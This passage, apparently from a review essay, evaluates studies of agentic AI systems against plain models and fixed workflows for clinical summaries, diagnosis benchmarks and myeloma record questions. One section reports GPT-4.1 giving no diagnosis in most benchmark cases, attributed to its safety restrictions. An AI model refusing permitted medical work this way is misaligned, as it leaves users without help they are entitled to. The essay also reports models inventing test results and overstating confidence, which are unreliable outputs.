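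Physicians reviewed 645 of these drafts and 649 summaries by clinicians, from five hospital sites. Reviewers were 22.2 percentage points more likely to sign off an AI draft with minor edits or none than a clinician's summary. They gave 26.2% of the AI drafts a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries.

The review was retrospective and the median stay was only three days, so these charts were probably easier to summarize than many, but a small model with one well-developed prompt still outscored working doctors. Outscoring doctors' own summaries is therefore poor evidence that a hospital needs a multi-step system. The London and Stanford results also can't be compared with each other, because the patients, models and rating methods all differed.

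### Taking out what the record does not support

AgenticSum focuses mainly on checking and correcting its summaries. Piya and Beheshti tested it on hospital notes from the MIMIC-IV database and a set of doctor-patient conversations, using Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Their main scores measure similarity to a reference summary. BLEU-2 counts shared words and word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two texts share, allowing gaps.

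| Version | Hospital notes: ROUGE-L | Hospital notes: BLEU-2 | Conversations: ROUGE-L | Conversations: BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 10.65 | 7.17 | 12.53 | 8.10 |
| Sentence selection, then a draft | 11.30 | 5.61 | 10.70 | 6.09 |
| With correction added | 11.42 | 7.85 | 11.21 | 8.92 |
| With the supervisor added | 21.62 | 12.61 | 24.99 | 15.80 |

The full system roughly doubled the plain model's ROUGE-L on both datasets. The intermediate versions, however, make it hard to say why.

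Selecting sentences lowered three of the four scores. The published formula may explain this. It adds up all the attention weights within a sentence, then divides by the number of attention heads (parallel sets of weights) times the number of tokens. But in each head, the weights for each token always sum to 1. With H heads and T tokens, the score is therefore

(H × T) / (H × T) = 1

for every sentence, whatever it contains. A formula that gives every sentence the same score can't pick out the important ones, although the researchers' code may calculate something different.

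Correction recovered most of the loss and left the system about level with the plain model, ahead on three scores and behind on one. Nearly all the improvement came when the supervisor was added, though it doesn't edit the text and only decides when to stop. The supervised version may have gone through more rounds of correction, but Piya and Beheshti don't report how many rounds each version used.

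There may also be an error in the figures. Seven of the eight standard deviations in the ablation are identical with and without the supervisor, even where the average doubled. All the conversation scores for the version with sentence selection also match, to two decimal places, those of ConTextual, an earlier system by the same researchers. The ablation is weak evidence about which stage helped.

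The other evaluations show smaller or narrower gains. A language model acting as judge rated the severity of invented content in the hospital summaries at 1.88 out of 5, compared with 2.11 for the plain model, but it also rated them less coherent (3.88, compared with 4.38). In a survey, 23 people compared a plain draft with a corrected one for each of three clinical notes. On average, they rated the invented content between 3.7 and 4.1 out of 5 in the plain drafts and between 1.9 and 2.1 in the corrected ones. All three plain drafts contained invented content, so the survey shows that the system can repair a bad draft, but not how often drafts need repair or whether correction ever makes a good one worse.

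One of the paper's examples shows the limits of this kind of correction. The note describes a patient with severe depression and chronic nausea who had suicidal thoughts, with a plan, the night before. The first draft invents a history of car accidents and wrongly calls the physical examination normal. The corrected version fixes both errors, and its score for factual consistency rises from 2.1 to 4.3, but neither version mentions the suicidal thoughts.

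### How one bad plan spread

Sonali and colleagues tested ReSUM on QMSum, a set of meeting transcripts with questions, and SQuALITY, a set of short stories with similar questions. They compared it with single calls, RAG and models they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. The strongest of these baselines was trained on examples that also included written reasons for each answer.

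| System | ROUGE-L on meetings | ROUGE-L on stories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, single call | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4-mini, single call | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Best RAG system | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned with reasons | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| ReSUM | 0.33 | 0.23 |

ReSUM scores 0.16 higher than the untrained Qwen model on meetings, but training a single model accounts for 0.11 of that gain. Dividing the work into roles could have added at most the remaining 0.05, which also includes the help of a second model, GPT-4-mini, as planner and critic. Three human raters also scored ReSUM higher than the fine-tuned baseline, 4.43 to 4.15 out of 5, but rated it slightly less fluent. On stories, ReSUM did not score best on every measure.

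In the ablation, ReSUM's score fell from 0.38 to 0.33 without the critic, to 0.32 without the planner and to 0.31 without the trained retriever. Sonali and colleagues label these scores ROUGE-L, but the full system's ROUGE-L in the main results is 0.33. The 0.38 matches its ROUGE-1, a measure of shared single words. If the ablation reports ROUGE-1, the best fine-tuned single model, at 0.35, beat every version of ReSUM that was missing a part.

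More useful than the scores is the researchers' account of how the system fails. They list 12 kinds of failure:

- **Planning:** selecting too much or too little of the transcript, giving vague instructions, or ignoring the critic's feedback.
- **Retrieval:** missing relevant turns or including irrelevant ones.
- **Summarising:** inventing content, covering the question incompletely, or leaving out key terms.
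- **Critique:** accepting an error, giving partial feedback, or giving advice that the other components can't act on.
- **Context:** drifting into unrelated topics.

They don't say how often each kind occurs. Three of the 12 are failures of the critic, so the component meant to catch mistakes also makes some.

In one example, the user asked for a summary of "the efficacy of the law" from a discussion about removing the legal defence of reasonable punishment. The planner selected turns 2 to 15 and 51 to 74 for retrieval, but the second range didn't exist. The retriever returned the first range and reported that it couldn't find the second. The summariser wrote an incomplete answer from the first range alone. The critic rejected it and correctly identified the plan as the cause. In the second round, the planner dropped the missing range, the retriever picked three turns from the first, and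 the critic accepted the new summary.

The critic recovered from a mistake that a fixed workflow over the whole transcript couldn't have made, since no model would have been choosing turn numbers. One line of code could also have caught the mistake by comparing the requested range with the transcript's length before any other component acted on the plan. A language model critic makes more sense for errors that code can't detect.

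### Finding what is missing

ReSUM's critic did catch an omission in another example, about a professor's view of a signal-processing filter. The retriever found the right passage, but the summary left out the proposal to combine the filter with two other methods. The critic caught this because the plan listed the proposal as something to cover. AgenticSum's checker had no such list when it missed the suicidal thoughts. Comparing each sentence of a summary with the record can reveal false statements, but finding omissions also requires some indication of what the summary should include.

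In a January 2026 experiment on discharge planning, GPT-4o-mini wrote plans for 50 patients from MIMIC-IV. Each plan had to include follow-up appointments, medication, patient education and symptom monitoring. With one attempt, 32% of the plans had all four. With a loop that could send an incomplete draft back to the model, 86% did, and the average time rose from 17.4 to 19.7 seconds. The model and patients were the same in both conditions, so this comes close to isolating the effect of self-correction. The model's own confidence was a poor substitute for a check, because it had reported high confidence in all of the incomplete one-attempt plans.

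However, the score only measures whether each kind of action appears, not whether the advice is good. A form with four compulsory fields might have achieved the same result more simply. Reusing stored context without a correction loop also raised the share of complete plans to 52%, so other changes to the system can affect the score.

The list is harder to write for a discharge summary because the important facts differ from patient to patient. Grolleau and colleagues proposed that a physician name a few critical facts about each patient, and that their jury of models check every draft for them. This would catch omissions the physician had anticipated. A simpler version could check for things that nearly every summary needs, such as the reason for each drug change. The developer can put either check at a fixed point in a workflow and limit the number of corrections, without letting the model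 choose its own steps.

Verification can't recover information that the model never receives. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the omissions in the Stanford pilot involved events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes the model read. Running the workflow again just before discharge would capture many of the late events, and the developer could add the laboratory and pathology results to the input.

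An agent could instead look for missing results itself, and in at least one study an agent wrote much better health summaries than its base model. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* reports that five clinicians, in a blinded comparison, judged summaries of 30 people's laboratory reports, wearable-device data and written information. They rated 96.4% of the agent's summaries as comprehensive, compared with 64.2% of the base model's, and 65% as useful or very useful, compared with 30%. The agent's citations were also more credible. Because the study compared a complete agent with its base model, it can't show how much of the gain came from letting the model choose its steps. Comparing the agent with a fixed workflow that had the same evidence and instructions would have been more informative.

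## Agent systems against plain models on clinical benchmarks

The personal health agent wrote better summaries than its base model, but that study covered one system and one task. Two larger studies compared agent systems with plain models on a range of clinical tasks. The agents did little better than the plain models on exam questions and plain-language summaries, but completed many more of the data-analysis tasks.

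### A general-purpose agent as the doctor

In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested two agent systems not designed for medicine. Manus is a commercial product that plans, acts and checks its work, using a web browser, a code runner and a file editor. OpenManus is an open-source counterpart with similar tools. The researchers ran OpenManus on Meta's Llama-4, so comparing it with Llama-4 alone keeps the model the same. The other plain models were GPT-4.1, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma-3.

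In the AgentClinic benchmark, a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, requests test results and must name a diagnosis within 20 turns. Its cases come from licensing-exam questions (MedQA, 214 cases), real hospital records (MIMIC, 200 cases) and picture challenges from the New England Journal of Medicine (120 cases). MedAgentsBench has 862 multiple-choice questions, each answered correctly by fewer than half of a panel of models. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions, from which Liu and colleagues used the 222 text and 58 picture questions in biology and medicine.

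| Benchmark | Llama-4 alone | Best other plain model | Original OpenManus | Best OpenManus version | Tokens, relative to Llama-4 | Time, relative to Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic MedQA | 51.4% | 37.4% (Qwen-3) | 48.1% | 60.3% | 12 times | 2.1 times |
| AgentClinic MIMIC | 21.0% | 19.5% (Qwen-3) | 24.0% | 28.0% | 12 times | 4.1 times |
| MedAgentsBench | 23.2% | 28.8% (GPT-4.1) | 30.3% | 30.3% | 106 times | 250 times |
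| Humanity's Last Exam, text | 5.0% | 8.1% (MedGemma) | 8.6% | 8.6% | 14 times | 1.6 times |

The last two columns show results for the best OpenManus version. It scored higher than Llama-4 in four comparisons, but only its lead on MedAgentsBench was statistically significant. Manus, which the researchers couldn't connect to AgentClinic, scored 16.1% on MedAgentsBench and 7.7% on Humanity's Last Exam.

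OpenManus took 20 seconds per multiple-choice question, 250 times Llama-4's average of 0.08 seconds. Llama-4's average was probably that low because the server handled many questions at once, so token use is a more informative comparison. On AgentClinic MedQA, the best OpenManus version diagnosed about 129 patients correctly and Llama-4 about 110. OpenManus used roughly 1.7 million extra tokens for each additional correct diagnosis. Nobody tested how well Llama-4 would have done with the same number of tokens.

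### Where the nine points came from

Even the plain model in AgentClinic decides what to ask the patient, which tests to request and when to commit to a diagnosis, so the benchmark doesn't compare an agent with a single call. OpenManus adds another loop, in which the model can search the web or run code before it replies.

That extra loop alone didn't help on MedQA, where the original OpenManus scored 3.3 points below Llama-4. Its score rose to 56.5% when the researchers told it to act as a physician's assistant and added worked examples meant to prevent invented facts, and to 60.3% when they also encouraged it to use tools whenever it was uncertain. Llama-4 alone never got the new instructions or examples, so prompting may explain some of the nine-point gap between it and the final system.

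The version with more tool use searched the web 2,049 times in 204 cases, but it also averaged 9.2 exchanges with the patient per diagnosis, compared with 6.5 for the original OpenManus. Researchers could prompt a plain model to ask more questions, which takes fewer resources than gathering evidence through web searches. In a pilot on 20 cases that tested limits of up to 20 internal steps, accuracy peaked at limits of five and seven.

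Some of the plain models' scores are also poor measures of medical ability. GPT-4.1 got 1.4% on AgentClinic MedQA, yet it nearly matched OpenManus on MedAgentsBench. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to GPT-4.1's safety restrictions. The model gave no diagnosis in more than 93% of the picture cases. MedGemma never reached a diagnosis in any AgentClinic case. Different instructions might have changed both models' results.

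On cases with images, OpenManus needed a tool for analysing medical images to match Llama-4. The original version scored 6 points below Llama-4 when the image came at the start and 12 points below when the doctor had to ask for it. Adding the tool brought OpenManus roughly level, with 27.5% against Llama-4's 25.0% in the first condition and 29.2% against 30.0% in the second.

OpenManus is also only one harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and how well it suited the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. On questions about long patient histories, the same Gemma 4 model scored 49% in one harness and 77% in another. That gap is larger than any in Liu and colleagues' comparison of OpenManus with Llama-4, so a different agent system could have produced a different result.

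### What the hallucination filter caught

Liu and colleagues counted two kinds of hallucination in OpenManus's reasoning on AgentClinic. Sometimes the agent asked the patient a question and then assumed an answer, and sometimes it made up the result of a test it had never requested. According to the study's abstract, safeguards filtered 89.9% of hallucinations.

That figure seems to compare two versions of the system. The original OpenManus produced 1,516 hallucinations across the MedQA and MIMIC cases, while 155 got past the filter in the version most strongly encouraged to use tools. Part of the drop came from better prompts, which reduced the number of hallucinations produced. The filter, a separate Llama-4 step that edited the agent's messages, stopped 73% to 85% of hallucinations, depending on the version and dataset.

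Even the improved version hallucinated in 97% of cases, and in about a third of cases at least one hallucination got past the filter. The researchers counted a hallucination as blocked if the doctor's words to the patient didn't treat it as fact. They classed the rest as affecting the diagnosis, but didn't test whether the diagnosis would otherwise have been different. Accuracy in the affected cases was not significantly lower, perhaps because a false assumption sometimes led the agent to ask more questions. There is no matching count for Llama-4 alone, so we can't tell from this study whether the agent loop made hallucinations more common.

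### Nine agents and one plain-language summary

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) also included conventional methods, meaning smaller models trained for one task. Of its four kinds of task, the closest to summarising a patient's record is lay summarisation, which rewrites a medical text for non-specialists. The model has the whole source text from the start, so it doesn't need to search for evidence.

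The multi-agent system was a pipeline of nine agents with roles such as "project director", "structure analyst", "metaphor analyst" and "proofreader". The agents worked in a fixed order, so the results provide little evidence about autonomy. Each agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote the single-call summaries.

Zhu and colleagues scored 100 summaries from each of five collections with ROUGE-L and SARI. ROUGE-L is the overlap measure also used in the AgenticSum and ReSUM tests. SARI compares the new text with both the source and the reference, and rewards a system for adding, deleting and keeping the right words. Each cell below gives ROUGE-L and then SARI, both out of 100. For the trained models, the cell gives the best score any of them achieved on each measure.

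| Collection | Short prompt | Detailed prompt with two examples | Nine-agent pipeline | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews | 33.7 / 38.3 | 35.6 / 38.6 | 34.3 / 38.5 | 42.2 / 39.8 |
| eLife articles | 29.4 / 42.9 | 33.1 / 43.9 | 30.2 / 42.8 | 47.1 / 46.3 |
| PLOS Genetics articles | 32.8 / 37.6 | 33.0 / 37.8 | 31.9 / 37.2 | 44.2 / 37.4 |
| Med-EASi short texts | 24.8 / 36.1 | 22.6 / 37.6 | 22.8 / 36.6 | 46.2 / 45.3 |
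| PLABA abstracts | 37.6 / 32.2 | 41.4 / 33.9 | 37.3 / 32.4 | 59.1 / 42.9 |

The pipeline did worse on nine of the ten scores than one call with a detailed prompt and two examples. Compared with the short prompt, which asked for a one-paragraph summary in plain terms, it did better on five and worse on five. Most of the differences are small, but there is no sign that the nine agents wrote better summaries than one call.

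The trained models' large lead is harder to interpret. Both measures give higher scores to text that resembles the reference, and these models had learned from hundreds or thousands of summaries in the same style. The two examples in the detailed prompt may have helped for the same reason. A clearer explanation in different words could have scored badly, and no patients judged the summaries. Style is less of a problem when comparing the pipeline with the short prompt, since neither had examples to copy.

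### Questions, predictions and data analysis

On MedQA's exam questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.5% when it answered directly and 87.3% when prompted to work step by step. The best of four multi-agent systems scored 85.3%. Taking the most common of several step-by-step answers gave 89.9%. Multi-agent systems did better on questions about medical images. On one set of radiology questions, the best of them scored 77.1%, compared with 69.6% for the best single-model method, but a conventional model trained on such questions scored 89.1%.

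Zhu and colleagues used AUROC to score predictions from patient records. For deaths in hospital, this is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 50%. On MIMIC patients, DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 76.9%, and a system in which several copies of it discussed each case scored 82.9%. The discussion improved the score but took more computation than using one copy, and GPT-4o alone still scored higher, at 86.0%. A small network trained on patient records reached 94.3%.

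The fourth task, workflow automation, had 100 data-analysis jobs on two hospital datasets. Some only required extracting figures, while others required building a predictive model, drawing a chart or writing a report. The published percentages correspond to 25 jobs of each type. The single model saw a description of the data and wrote Python code. The three agent systems, SmolAgents, OpenManus and Owl, could also run code and use other tools.

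| | Single model | SmolAgents | OpenManus | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction, correct | 19 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Predictive modelling, correct | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Charts, correct | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Reports, top grade | 1 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Produced no result | 34 | 11 | 16 | 52 |

SmolAgents and OpenManus got 13 more tasks right than the single model and were much more likely to produce an output. Nearly all the improvement was in modelling and report tasks, which take several steps that depend on one another. For extraction, a single call was enough. The results fit the idea that autonomy helps when a model can test its work as it goes.

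The size of the gain is less certain. Owl had similar abilities but did worse than the single model, so the design of the agent system mattered a great deal. In 10 of the 25 modelling jobs, the fault recorded for the single model was that it didn't save its predictive model, which one extra line in the prompt might have fixed. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test a fixed workflow that writes the code, runs it and sends any error back for correction.

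### Whether newer models change the picture

The results only partly support the objection that these benchmarks give tools little chance to help because exam questions mainly test knowledge a model already has. OpenManus's one significant gain over Llama-4 was on multiple-choice questions, and newer models gain much more from tools on Humanity's Last Exam. A summary of Anthropic's tests, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. These scores cover the whole exam, not just the medical part. Web search may also find discussions of the questions, so Anthropic blocked known sources and marked answers wrong if the model had looked them up.

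The age of the models is a more serious problem. OpenManus's 8.6% was the best text score in Liu and colleagues' study, but by August 2026 the leading model on the full exam had reached 55.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Newer models have improved scores far more than adding OpenManus did. A stronger model could also change the value of an agent loop, because it may use tools better or need them less.

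*MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 862 questions as Liu and colleagues to test models trained to reason before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 27.8% alone and about 35% with MDAgents, a system that uses more agents on questions that seem harder. Shao and colleagues conclude that agent systems and reasoning models complement each other. However, telling o3-mini to write out its reasoning gave about 33%, which is most of the gain from MDAgents. With the other three models they tried in MDAgents, that instruction did better than the agents.

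Nobody appears to have rerun either benchmark study with the models of late 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026), which gave models summaries of 72 real cases and scored the treatments they recommended against 1,147 criteria. Each criterion was worth between −10 and +10 points, and a case's score was the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

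The design nearly isolates one kind of autonomy. In one system, a main agent divided the work among four preset subagents, for drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests. In the other, the main agent decided which subagents to create and wrote their instructions. Both systems could search the web and medical literature, and ended with a fact-checking agent. The totals below are sums of the published scores for the four areas of treatment.

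| Model | Single call | Preset subagents | Subagents chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.513 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.524 | 0.584 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.527 | not tested | 0.577 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.545 | not tested | 0.594 |

All five models did better with the most autonomous design than in a single call, and the three strongest gained about 0.05 each. Letting the model choose its subagents worked better than the preset arrangement for two of the three models tested both ways and made almost no difference for the third. These results are the best evidence in these studies that autonomy can help with a clinical task whose inputs and output are set in advance.

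These results call for caution because the differences are about one to two times the uncertainty in a single score (0.025 for the top one). A Gemini model wrote the scoring criteria from the doctors' actual decisions and its own web and literature searches, which may favour systems that search the same sources. The single-call score for Opus 4.8 also looks odd, because its published breakdown has exactly zero for further tests. Scores were also far from perfect. An oncologist spent almost 16 hours checking ten answers from the Gemini 3.5 Flash version of the most autonomous system and found 75 errors, including 15 wrong recommendations and 12 missing ones.

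*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used simulated consultations much like AgentClinic's, but with more recent models. It tested Doctorina, a commercial system that coordinates several specialised components, on 150 invented patients. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis was right in 82.0% of cases, compared with 78.7% for Kimi K3 and 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, both used on their own. Opus 5 scored slightly higher on its proposed tests and treatment plans. In a second run of Doctorina, its lead over Opus 5 in diagnosis was no longer statistically significant, and it was clearly behind on treatment. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the system's components from that of its underlying models.

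### Scoring the route to a diagnosis

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (PLOS Medicine), Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) object that final answers are the wrong thing to score. They argue that a correct diagnosis reached through excessive or badly ordered tests is not equivalent to one reached efficiently. The paper cites the OpenManus study, which two of its four authors also worked on, as evidence that tools don't automatically make clinical behaviour reliable.

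They propose scoring three more things. Action appropriateness is whether the agent acts sensibly at each point. Process safety is whether it avoids dangerous steps, such as recommending a drug without checking for reasons the patient shouldn't take it. Resource stewardship is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures and referrals. For a patient with abdominal pain, a benchmark would check whether the agent used the history to choose blood tests and the results of those tests to choose scans. Since good doctors may proceed differently, panels of clinicians would define a range of acceptable approaches.

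Results from *KlinikeBench* (2026) suggest that models look less capable when they are scored on the whole assessment rather than on the diagnosis alone. Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 simulated cases but completed the whole assessment in only 29.4%. It asked most of the essential questions but often skipped required actions. In *ClinVerse* (2026), another simulated clinic, a medical model called Lingshu-32B diagnosed comparatively well despite rarely requesting an examination.

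Process scores wouldn't necessarily favour agents. An agent that orders more tests to gain a few points of accuracy could lose those points on stewardship. Process scores also matter most when the steps themselves have consequences, such as an unnecessary scan for a patient. When a model summarises an existing record, opening an irrelevant note harms nobody. The steps it takes still affect cost and what it overlooks, but token counts and a good omission score can measure both.

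## Answering questions from long myeloma records: four ways to find the evidence

How a system searches a patient's record largely determines what it misses. Records of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, are a hard test because patients have a series of treatments over many years, and each choice depends on what they have already had and how well it worked. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich compared an agent with three other ways of answering questions from such records. The agent agreed with experts most often, but most of its lead seems to come from written clinical instructions that the other systems didn't have.

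### The records and the questions

The hospital had records for 811 patients, with 44,962 documents in German and 1.3 million laboratory values. The researchers tested the systems on 100 of these patients, asking five questions about each. The questions came from 48 templates at three levels of complexity.

| Level | Templates | What the answer requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | One document or laboratory entry | Has the patient had CAR-T therapy (treatment with modified immune cells)? |
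| 2 | 18 | Several documents or dates | When did each cycle of the drug bortezomib start, and at what dose? |
| 3 | 10 | Applying a set of criteria to evidence from across the record | Which criteria for CAR-T therapy does the patient meet? |

Two of four oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. This left 469 patient–question pairs with a reference answer. Most answers counted as right or wrong, while lists received an F1 score. When both oncologists gave an answer, they agreed 61% of the time on the hardest questions (level 3), compared with 83% at level 1.

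### How each system finds its evidence

All four systems used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that the hospital could run on its own hardware. They also used the same two-line answer format, so the format can't explain the agent's lead.

One-pass RAG is the basic kind, with a single search that matches passages to the question by similarity of meaning.

Iterative RAG first rewrites the question as several narrower searches. Code runs each search by keyword and by meaning, merges the results, and uses a second model to rank them by relevance. If the evidence seems insufficient, the system searches again.

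In the full-context method, code adds documents and laboratory values to the prompt, newest first, until the model's context window is full, so the oldest documents in a very long record are left out.

The agent first chooses from a library of 41 "skills", which are written instructions for particular clinical tasks. One might explain how to reconstruct a patient's treatment history, or which document to trust when two conflict. The agent then writes a plan listing its searches, the evidence each should find and when to stop. It can search reports by keyword, type and date, fetch laboratory values, and use four calculators for disease stage and transplant risk. After each result, it can search again, move to the next step or answer.

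Code limits the agent's autonomy. It allows at most eight rounds of tool use, blocks repeated searches and broadens searches that return nothing. It also applies fixed rules to conflicting evidence. For example, a treatment the patient received overrides one that a doctor only planned.

### Agreement with the experts

The table shows average agreement over ten runs. It includes two more systems that help explain the results: one much like iterative RAG but without the repeated rounds, and the agent without its skill library.

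| System | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass RAG | 71.5% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 48.9% | 2.3 seconds |
| Rewriting and reranking, one round | 76.1% | 84.7% | 77.7% | 53.9% | not given |
| Iterative RAG | 75.4% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 55.4% | 6.6 seconds |
| Full context | 75.8% | 85.0% | 75.7% | 55.7% | 5.0 seconds |
| Agent | 79.6% | 86.2% | 79.5% | 65.1% | 20.9 seconds |
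| Agent without skills | 76.6% | 86.0% | 77.9% | 53.3% | not given |

The agent's overall lead of 3.8 percentage points over full context was statistically significant. Its 9.4-point lead at level 3 was also significant, but its smaller leads at levels 1 and 2 were not.

Eight of the 90 level 3 questions account for about a third of the agent's lead over full context at that level. All eight use the same template, which requires a table of the criteria for CAR-T therapy. The agent averaged 58.8% on them and full context averaged 21.2%, a difference equivalent to about three questions.

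The agent's advantage also seemed to depend on record length. For the 90 patients with shorter records, it had no statistically significant advantage over full context or iterative RAG. For the ten with the longest records, it scored 75.3%, compared with 61.8% for full context. Those records were roughly 245,000 tokens or longer, about twice what the model can read at once, so full context had to leave much of them out. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only 47 questions about these ten patients.

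The researchers also tested the systems, without adapting them, on 89 questions about 20 patients from the American MIMIC-IV database. The agent again scored highest, at 84.9%, followed by one-pass RAG (79.2%), iterative RAG (77.9%) and full context (74.1%). The agent's lead over one-pass RAG is about five questions, and the confidence intervals overlap. One-pass RAG had come last in Munich, so the order of the other three systems doesn't look stable.

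### What the agent got wrong

The senior haematologist reviewed all 115 answers from the agent's lowest-scoring run that differed from the reference. Fifty were defensible or better than the reference. Another 57 were errors, 33 of them serious enough to change a clinical decision. The remaining eight were partly correct or invalid.

The agent's 57 errors make up 12.2% of all answers, close to the 13.6% rate at which the oncologists had disagreed with each other. But an overall agreement score doesn't measure severity, and 58% of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements.

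Fourteen of the 33 serious errors were on level 1 questions, which a single document could answer. Errors at this level happened mostly because the search missed the relevant document. At level 3, the agent more often had the evidence but combined it incorrectly, which more searching wouldn't fix. The haematologist reviewed only the agent's errors, so the study can't show whether the other systems made fewer serious ones.

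### What produced the gain

Without the skill library, the agent's overall score fell from 79.6% to 76.6%, less than a point above full context. The agent could still plan, choose and repeat its searches, and use the calculators, but it lost its advantage on complex questions. Its level 3 score fell to 53.3%, below both full context and iterative RAG.

The other parts contributed little. Removing the planning step, the structured memory or the search filters lowered the overall score by at most 0.4 points. Removing the calculators didn't change it, and on the 45 staging questions the full agent did slightly worse than every other system that could read the record. Letting the agent choose among its 41 skills, instead of giving it all of them at once, raised its score by only 0.3 points but cut the instructions from about 49,000 tokens to 8,000.

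Repeating the search didn't help either. Iterative RAG scored 0.7 points lower than the similar system that searched in one round, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study should also have tested full context with the same written instructions. Adding these 8,000 tokens to the prompt would be easy, and the result would show how much of the gain requires an agent. The instructions may work only in combination with the agent's searches, as Moll and colleagues suggest when they describe the parts as interdependent. The instructions may also suit the study's questions unusually well, because the researchers had finalised the question templates before they built the system.

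The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of system.

| Model | Iterative RAG | Full context | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.1% | 68.4% | 77.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 68.2% | 72.0% | 77.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76.5% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.4% | 81.3% | 81.6% |

The agent improved results most for the models that did worst without it. With Gemma 4, it had no advantage over iterative RAG, and Gemma 4 with iterative RAG had the highest overall score on the Munich questions. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with a model about a quarter of its size would have helped this hospital more than building the agent did. Privacy rules kept the researchers from testing the strongest commercial models, which the agent may improve even less.

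Cahoon and colleagues tested an agent without clinical instructions on real records at Stanford and found that it recalled fewer facts than a single call given the most recent notes. The agent's recall was 0.20 lower on questions that needed evidence from several places than on simpler ones, while the single call's was 0.12 lower. In Munich, by contrast, the agent's advantage grew with complexity. The two drops at Stanford are only roughly comparable, since the agent's figure averages two models and the single call's averages nine. The Stanford agent also had only a keyword search that showed the first 100 characters of each matching note, so better tools might have helped it.

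### Choosing the hospital stay, then the document

The Munich agent had so many parts that it is hard to isolate the effect of letting the model choose evidence. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital*, came closer to testing that choice alone. They proposed a hospital system that files each patient's documents by admission. Each patient has a list describing every admission in a sentence, and each admission has a similar list of its documents. The model picks the relevant admissions from the patient's list, then picks documents from those admissions' lists. The model chooses the evidence, but the developer fixes the order of the two steps.

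The test used 300 questions about 100 MIMIC-IV patients. One baseline was a RAG system that retrieved up to ten documents. When a question contained an admission number, code first limited the search to that admission. Recall and precision below refer to the documents each system retrieved.

| Evidence needed | Model's choice: recall | Filtered RAG: recall | Model's choice: precision | Filtered RAG: precision |
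|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.860 | 0.167 |
| Two or three documents from one admission | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.840 | 0.441 |
| Documents from several admissions | 0.846 | 0.701 | 0.638 | 0.449 |

When the question named the admission, one line of filtering code found more of the evidence than the model did. The model's choice was clearly better on the 100 questions about several admissions, only 21 of which included an admission number. One of these questions asked how a patient's lactate level had changed between brain surgery and a later admission for an infected wound. The model identified the two admissions and opened only the blood-gas results from each.

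The model was better at choosing admissions than at choosing documents within them. When the system loaded every document in the chosen admissions, recall across all 300 questions was 0.977. When the model also picked documents within those admissions, recall fell to 0.877, though the average number of documents also fell, from 22 to about six. For a summary, where omission is the main danger, it could be better to let the model choose the admissions and have code load all of their documents.

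The gap between 0.846 and 0.701 probably overstates the benefit. The model retrieved 13 documents per question in that group, compared with fewer than ten for filtered RAG. The same model, Kimi K2.5, also wrote the contents lists, used them to write the questions, and helped decide which documents counted as needed, which favours a system that navigates by those lists. The difference in answer quality, also scored by Kimi K2.5, was smaller, at 4.11 against 3.95 out of 5.

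### Agentic and fixed search outside medicine

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared a fixed pipeline with an agent at each stage of the search process. The agent's only tool was the pipeline's document search, and at each turn it could search or answer. The tests covered financial questions, general questions, claims to check against Wikipedia, and a forum about English grammar.

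For the quality of the search results, the researchers used NDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. When one document is relevant and it appears at position r, the score is

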